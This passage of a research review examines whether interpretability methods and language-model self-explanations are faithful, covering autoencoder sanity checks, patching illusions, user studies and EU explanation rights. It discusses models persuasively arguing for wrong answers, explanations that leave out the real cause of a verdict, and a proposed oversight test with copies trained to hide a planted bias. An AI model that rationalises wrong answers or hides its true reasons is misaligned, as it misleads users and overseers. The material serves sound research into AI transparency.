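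where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. In the case of the two copies, the circuits tie at zero when the only question is what the network normally outputs, and separate when the questions include changes to $A$ and $B$. Adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. If some remain tied, the researcher should report all of them instead of presenting one as the mechanism.

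A circuit found from a sample of prompts is an estimate, so it also needs a margin of error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) studies how the discovered circuits vary when researchers resample the prompts, paraphrase them, or choose a different contrasting prompt for patching. If a paper reports only one circuit from one set of prompts, readers can't tell how much of it would stay the same under such changes.

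Exploratory work is exempt, since its purpose is to come up with hypotheses. The proposal also doesn't say which questions an explanation should answer. A researcher could pick questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers could at least see which ones were chosen.

### Sparse autoencoders with random directions

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how well it rebuilds activations and how well a short label predicts when each feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The scores were similar to those for trained models in many settings, especially for the larger models.

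These scores didn't capture a difference between the trained and random models. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random models still mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens. The labels for these simple features may have been accurate, because a random network preserves information about which token it was given. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

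Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

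The true directions in real models are unknown, so there they compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. Under the mildest restriction, each direction started at random and had to stay close to where it started. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

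However, "close" only meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which allows up to 36% of a direction's squared length to come from training. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active also trained normally. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one design explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%, and editing scores fell to about 0.6. Training clearly helps, but a completely random dictionary still scores much higher than it should if these scores measured how well an autoencoder discovers the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the scores and do not reject sparse autoencoders.

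### The same data and a different seed

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of those features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest viewing the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

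Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly answer this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75% of the time, though GPT-2 is a much older model and the dictionary had about 16,000 features. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often.

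As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe the same flat map using north and east or north-east and south-east, and both can be correct. If an explanation of a hiring decision cites one feature, the investigator should check that the feature reappears in a run with a new seed. A feature that does is a better candidate for something the model uses, although every run could contain the same error.

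### The right output by another route

Attribution graphs depend on a replacement model that imitates the original, and an imitation can produce the same outputs through a different computation, as a lookup table can. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the risk that an explanation drawn from a transcoder may fail when the model is given unfamiliar data.

The cross-layer transcoders used for the Dallas example may misrepresent a computation with several sequential steps as a sum of single-step ones. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this error in a transcoder trained on a toy network whose workings were known. The error would hide an intermediate step rather than invent one, so it does not undermine the finding that the model went through Texas. But it casts some doubt on the arrows that ran directly from Dallas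 to Austin, which might reflect a real shortcut or be a product of the transcoder.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a model whose feed-forward blocks are designed to add up a few known vectors. The vectors the transcoder found were on average 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those the autoencoder found. This supports the move from autoencoders to transcoders, at least in a model built to suit both methods.

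Lindsey and colleagues' main defence is that they tested their graphs on the original model. Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the check somewhat independent, since a transcoder that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and requires that changing the replacement model have the same effect as changing the original. This is a good requirement because it tests the whole replacement model, not only the few features an investigator chose to examine.

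### Waking a dormant pathway

An intervention on the original model can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that simply copies its input $x$. It has three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Only the third number carries the input through to the output. The first also carries the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

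Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its input in the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. To test this, they run the network on 1, which gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch in the value along that direction from a run on 5. The patch has to raise $h_1 + h_2$ from 1 to 5, and it splits the increase equally, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch worked by switching on $h_2$, which is never on in normal use, even though the test appears to confirm the researcher's theory.

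They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched automatically for a single direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the model has no preference between the two names on average.

| Patch | Preference removed | Answers changed |
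|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction within that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the list that all blocks add to | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping one direction inside the block removed nearly half of the preference, even though swapping the entire block did nothing useful. Either the block contains two signals that normally cancel out, or the patch created a pathway that the model doesn't use. Makelov and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely. They accept the direction in the shared list as real because it kept nearly all of its effect when they removed the inert part.

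Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They note that patching along $h_3$, the obviously correct direction in the toy network, also loses most of its effect when the inert part of the direction is removed: the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But this happens only if the shortened direction is not rescaled. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length, the output is 5 for both the correct and the misleading direction. The toy network is too simple for this check to distinguish them.

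Their other, stronger objection is that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of answers. They would count that as a failure to find anything, and their own studies routinely score far higher. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so shifting half of the preference matters even if the answer stays the same. A researcher who requires a high rate of changed answers would have avoided this mistake, but could also miss a component that does contribute.

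### When several explanations are true

Wu and colleagues also argue that a network can implement one function in two ways at once. The formula $x - x + x$ copies its input, and there is no fact about which of the two positive terms is the real copy. Makelov and colleagues concede this for their toy network, where a change of coordinates turns the misleading direction into the correct one. They say that in a language model, such a change would mix activations from different components.

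Explanations at different levels of detail can be true together. One can describe a screening model as comparing experience with the job description, and also describe the attention heads that do the comparing. Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of detail, so the explanations they counted were real rivals. They suggest that rivals may not matter if people only want to predict and control the model. That is often true for an employer. If two circuits imply the same result when the applicant's name changes, it makes no difference which one the employer believes. If they imply different results, the employer can change the name and rule one out.

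### Does an explanation draw on the cause of the answer?

A model's explanation of an answer it has already given may draw on the computation behind the answer, or it may only be a story that fits. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks what evidence could show that an explanation draws on the computation. The experiment adds to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that a domain expert chose a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert.

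The model might still use the expert's opinion when it writes its explanation, without mentioning it. Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim: a few components account for most of the effect, copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation, or a probe can recover the opinion from the activations. Eftekharizadeh argues that each needs a control that keeps everything as similar as possible but removes the identity of the thing under test. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ the effect of the control, the evidence is only the difference:

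$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

In the most striking case, a direction in the activations recovered which option the expert had named with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Changing activations along it clearly affected the explanation's next word, and did so more than changing them along a random direction of similar geometry. A further control, which many papers would have left out, fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled labels. That direction could not represent the expert's choice, yet it reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. This is likely because any direction fitted to these activations follows the ways they vary most, and moving activations along those changes the model's output whatever they represent.

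None of the three main models passed. A fourth passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, and the comparison changed both which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the test data and reports both problems alongside the pass. The failures leave it unestablished that models use the causes of their answers when explaining them through the pathways tested. Models may use another pathway, so the failures don't show that they ignore those causes.

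### Which control for which claim

A control is useful only if it could have shown that the claim being tested was wrong, so researchers have to choose each control to fit the claim.

| Claim about a screening model | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It has worked out the applicant's gender from the résumé | Run the same probe on randomised copies of the model | The copies do as well |
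| Its verdict uses a "gender" direction | Make edits of equal size along a direction fitted to scrambled labels | The verdict changes as much |
| That direction belongs to the model's normal computation | Patch the whole component, and patch the direction without its inert part | The effect disappears |
| A certain feature is one of the model's own concepts | Retrain the autoencoder with new seeds, and compare it with random directions | The feature does not return, or random directions do as well |
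| A certain circuit produces the verdict | Break and restore single components, and look for rival circuits | A rival predicts the results equally well |
| A graph from a replacement model shows the cause | Make the same change in the original model, including on unfamiliar résumés | The predicted effect does not appear |
| The model's explanation draws on the cause of its verdict | Copy in activations from a case with a different cause | The explanation changes just as much as with the true cause |

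*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines breaking and restoring to tell whether a circuit component needs all of its inputs, needs only one, or adds them up.

Suppose an intervention along a gender direction shrinks the gap in interview rates from 10 points to 1. If an equally large edit along a scrambled direction shrinks the gap to 8, then 7 of the 9 points are specific to gender, and the claim that the model uses gender is well supported. If the scrambled edit shrinks the gap to 2, only 1 point is specific to gender, and the first result alone would have been badly misleading. Most of these controls don't require retraining the language model, so the computation they need is a poor reason to omit them.

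If a search of the activations finds no such direction, that is only weak evidence that gender doesn't affect the verdicts. An employer who needs to know should also change the names on many real résumés and count how many verdicts change.

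## Whether an explanation must be faithful to be useful

Testing an explanation against randomised copies of a model is worthwhile only if someone needs to know what the model did, and many readers don't. A recruiter may only want to decide whether an applicant deserves an interview, and good reasons for or against would help even if the model never used them. Sun calls this quality "utility" and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

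Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) consider self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful, but think they can still be highly actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and take concrete steps.

### Arguments to weigh, and a front for technical methods

The first proposal is to treat a self-explanation as an argument. In medicine, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could also argue different sides of a case, so that the person deciding considers more than one view.

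Herrewijnen and colleagues also want language models to translate technical results for people who can't read them. Suppose an engineer finds that removing an applicant's postcode changes a screening model's decision in 6 of 10 runs. A language model could put that into a sentence the applicant understands, but it could also overstate the result or add a reason that nobody tested. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend tight prompts, a fixed format and a step that checks the text. The explanation is then based on the engineer's experiment, and it is faithful as long as the language model reports the result accurately.

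They add the condition that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" to all of this. This is hard to reconcile with their first proposal, because they also write that an argument's value does not come from revealing how the model reached its conclusion. The condition is too strong for arguments. A doctor who looks up the blood test that a model cites is acting on the blood test, so it doesn't matter whether the model used it. But the condition is right for a rejected applicant who tries to fix the stated problem, because she is acting on a claim about the model.

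### Whether explanations help people catch wrong answers

An argument helps someone check an answer only if it is less convincing when the answer is wrong. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) studied how well models can argue for wrong answers. The researchers took 500 commonsense questions, picked the second-best answer to each, and told three commercial models to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was (1, 3 or 5) before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's, and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

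In one of their examples, the task was to say whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second said only that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. The second clearly follows from the first. GPT-4 generated an argument for "neutral" on the grounds that the second sentence left out the clothes and the path, which replaces the question of whether the sentence follows with whether it is complete. Another model, used to detect persuasive techniques, flagged this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the explanations for such problems.

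Two of the three increases are tiny, though. Before any explanation, the ratings for the same questions ranged from 2.96 to 3.74, a wider gap than any explanation produced. The researchers also told the models to be persuasive and not to admit that another answer was possible. The experiment shows that a model can make a wrong answer look better, but not how often ordinary self-explanations do so.

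Other evidence suggests that explanations make people agree with a model more in general. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones, according to *PaperTrail* (2026) and *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants saw an AI system's answer alone, with probabilities, with an expert's explanation, or with an explanation written by a language model. Those who read the language model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. The published figures imply that accepting every answer from the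 AI system would have given a score of 60%, and only the group with the language model's explanations did better. Even this group answered incorrectly on more than half of the questions the AI system got wrong.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested 208 people on fact-checking. Each person saw eight claims that Qwen2.5 14B had judged true or false, half of them wrongly. The screen showed the verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened with a click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group read a sentence that just restated the verdict and percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research.

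The table gives both kinds of success, and the last column averages them so that an explanation gets no credit for making people accept everything. Someone who accepts every answer scores 50.

| Task and support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 45.0 |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 45.0 |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 52.3 |
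| LSAT, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 68.4 |
| Fact-checking, no explanation | 72.8% | 64.5% | 68.7 |
| Fact-checking, verdict explained | 76.1% | 60.5% | 68.3 |
| Fact-checking, uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 67.9% | 69.6 |

On the LSAT, participants "caught" an error if they gave the right answer instead. In the fact-checking study, they only had to ask for more research, which they also did for about a quarter of the correct verdicts.

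In the fact-checking study, the explanations did not significantly change how much people relied on the system, but they changed how people checked the claims. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Participants with explanations read less, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Some also found mistakes by noticing where the explanation did not match the documents. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, which would be a concern if the explanations were worse.

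Warren and colleagues used only eight claims and chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so the 7-point gap between the two explanation groups in wrong answers caught could be a real effect, even if it is smaller than that. They also edited the explanations for consistency, so a model's unedited explanations might do worse.

Differences in what readers could check help reconcile these results. In the fact-checking study, readers could open the documents with one click, and an LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it. Readers have no such way to check an argument about a fact they can't look up. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring this property directly as verifiability, defined as whether a justification helps someone judge if a given answer is correct. It concludes that improving verifiability requires outside information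 suited to the subject.

None of these studies compared faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. The fact-checking experiment came closest. Its uncertainty explanations were built around passages that had influenced the model's certainty, while its verdict explanations came from ordinary prompting. The uncertainty explanations did not do significantly better, but the two kinds also differed in what they explained.

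### One refused loan, four uses

Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan, and writes that the applicant's income is too low for the repayments.

A loan officer can check the model's answer by comparing the income with the repayments, whether or not the model made the same comparison. A sound argument is enough for this check if the officer can verify its premises and look for what it leaves out, such as savings. Even false explanations can improve decisions, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented heat maps did, but an officer can't count on that.

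If a loan applicant contests a refusal and a person at the bank will judge her application afresh, she can argue that she can afford the loan, and needs to know little about the model. But she needs a faithful explanation if she wants to show that the bank used wrong data or an unlawful factor, or to find out what to change before applying again. If the explanation cites her income but the model refused her because of her address, she could prove that her income is sufficient and still be refused by the same model next month. The explanation has to correctly identify the facts that decided the case and what would have changed the result, but it doesn't have to describe attention heads or features.

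An engineer who is debugging the model also needs the true cause, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause leaves the fault in place. However, the explanation can start as a guess. If the engineer tests it before changing anything, a false guess only wastes time. Anthropic's researchers tested their guess about the unwanted Russian replies in this way. An engineer can also use results that would mean nothing to the applicant. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that techniques valuable for auditing and debugging do not automatically work as explanations for users.

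Oversight is the most demanding use of explanations. A regulator or compliance team watching thousands of decisions wants to learn the reasons that a model's explanations leave out. Sound arguments are almost no help here, because almost every application has some weakness. A model that discriminates can produce a respectable reason for each refusal, and every one of those reasons may be true of the applicant. The justifications in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study never mentioned race or gender. The overseer needs either a true account that includes any cause that would matter or a method that doesn't rely on explanations, such as changing the names on many applications. Rudin would avoid the difficulty by using a model simple enough to read.

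For this reason, Herrewijnen and colleagues' least convincing suggestion is that self-explanations could support audits of decisions a model makes by itself. They do accept that high-stakes systems without human supervision need stronger guarantees and monitoring in addition to self-explanations.

### What European law asks for

EU law gives people rights to an explanation mainly so that they can contest decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

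The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight. The Vienna court handling the dispute asked what an explanation has to contain, and whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify it.

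The Court of Justice of the EU held in February 2025 that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible so that the person can express a view on the decision and challenge it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

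Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it mainly matters when a person makes the final decision with a model's help. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that last summer's amendments left the article unchanged.

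Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026. The law firm COBALT (2026) reports that the amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that they did not change the Act's general application date. The amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), postpones the main rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III, which now apply to recruitment and credit systems from 2 December 2027. The regulation does not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

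The right may still have little force before December 2027 because the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. Under another provision, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this would exclude a screening model that a private employer installed in 2026 and never changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

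Neither text requires faithfulness in the technical sense, since neither uses the term, names a test or sets an acceptable error rate. But the words "actually applied" in the ruling require the explanation to be true of the process, so a reason that merely sounds right would not satisfy them. The explanation must show which data mattered and how, at a level an ordinary person can follow. Article 86 is less explicit. An invented account of the system's role would hardly be "meaningful", but the main elements of a recruiter's decision could be the recruiter's own reasons instead of the model's.

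The ruling is harder to apply to a language model than to a credit score. An expert appointed by the Vienna court could list what CK should receive: the data used, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the information. A language model has no comparable formula to disclose, and asking the model for its reasons does not tell an employer which principles it applied.

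The suggestion about different data is more practical. An employer can rerun the model on the same application with one fact changed and report the result, for example that two more years of experience would have produced a "Yes" in 9 runs out of 10. That statement can be true even if no one understands the network, but it doesn't cover facts the employer didn't think to change.

### What would settle the question for each use

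Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that measure whether self-explanations improve people's accuracy, confidence and speed and reduce their workload, compared with no explanation or a simpler one. The experiments would test whether the explanations are useful, but not whether they must be faithful to be useful, because none of the comparisons varies faithfulness.

To test whether people need faithful explanations to check answers, researchers could train a model to follow a known rule, so that they know its true reasons. One group of participants would see those reasons, another would see a sound argument that the model did not use, and a third would see no explanation. All three would get the same evidence and the same mix of right and wrong answers. If the true reasons don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the sound arguments do, checking answers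 does not require faithfulness. The experiment should include people who can't solve the problems themselves, as Palod and colleagues' study does, because they depend most on the explanation.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is useful for contesting a decision by changing the fact it names and running the application again. The verdict should change when the explanation implies that it will, and should change less often when researchers alter facts the explanation doesn't mention. A court would have to settle the legal question, and the clearest case would be one in which a lender gives a reason written by a language model and the applicant shows that correcting the supposed problem doesn't change the model's verdict.

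Researchers could test whether debugging requires faithful explanations by planting a fault in a model and giving teams of engineers different explanations of the resulting behaviour. They would compare how long each team takes to fix the fault and whether the fix works on new inputs. If an unfaithful explanation leads to a lasting fix as quickly as a faithful one, it is good enough for debugging.

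To test whether explanations help with oversight, researchers could plant a preference in some copies of a model, train some of those copies to hide it, and leave other copies unmodified. One group of overseers would try to identify the biased copies with access to the explanations, while a second group could only change the inputs and compare the verdicts. If the first group finds no more biased copies than the second at the same rate of false alarms, the explanations are not contributing to oversight, even if they score as faithful on other tests.
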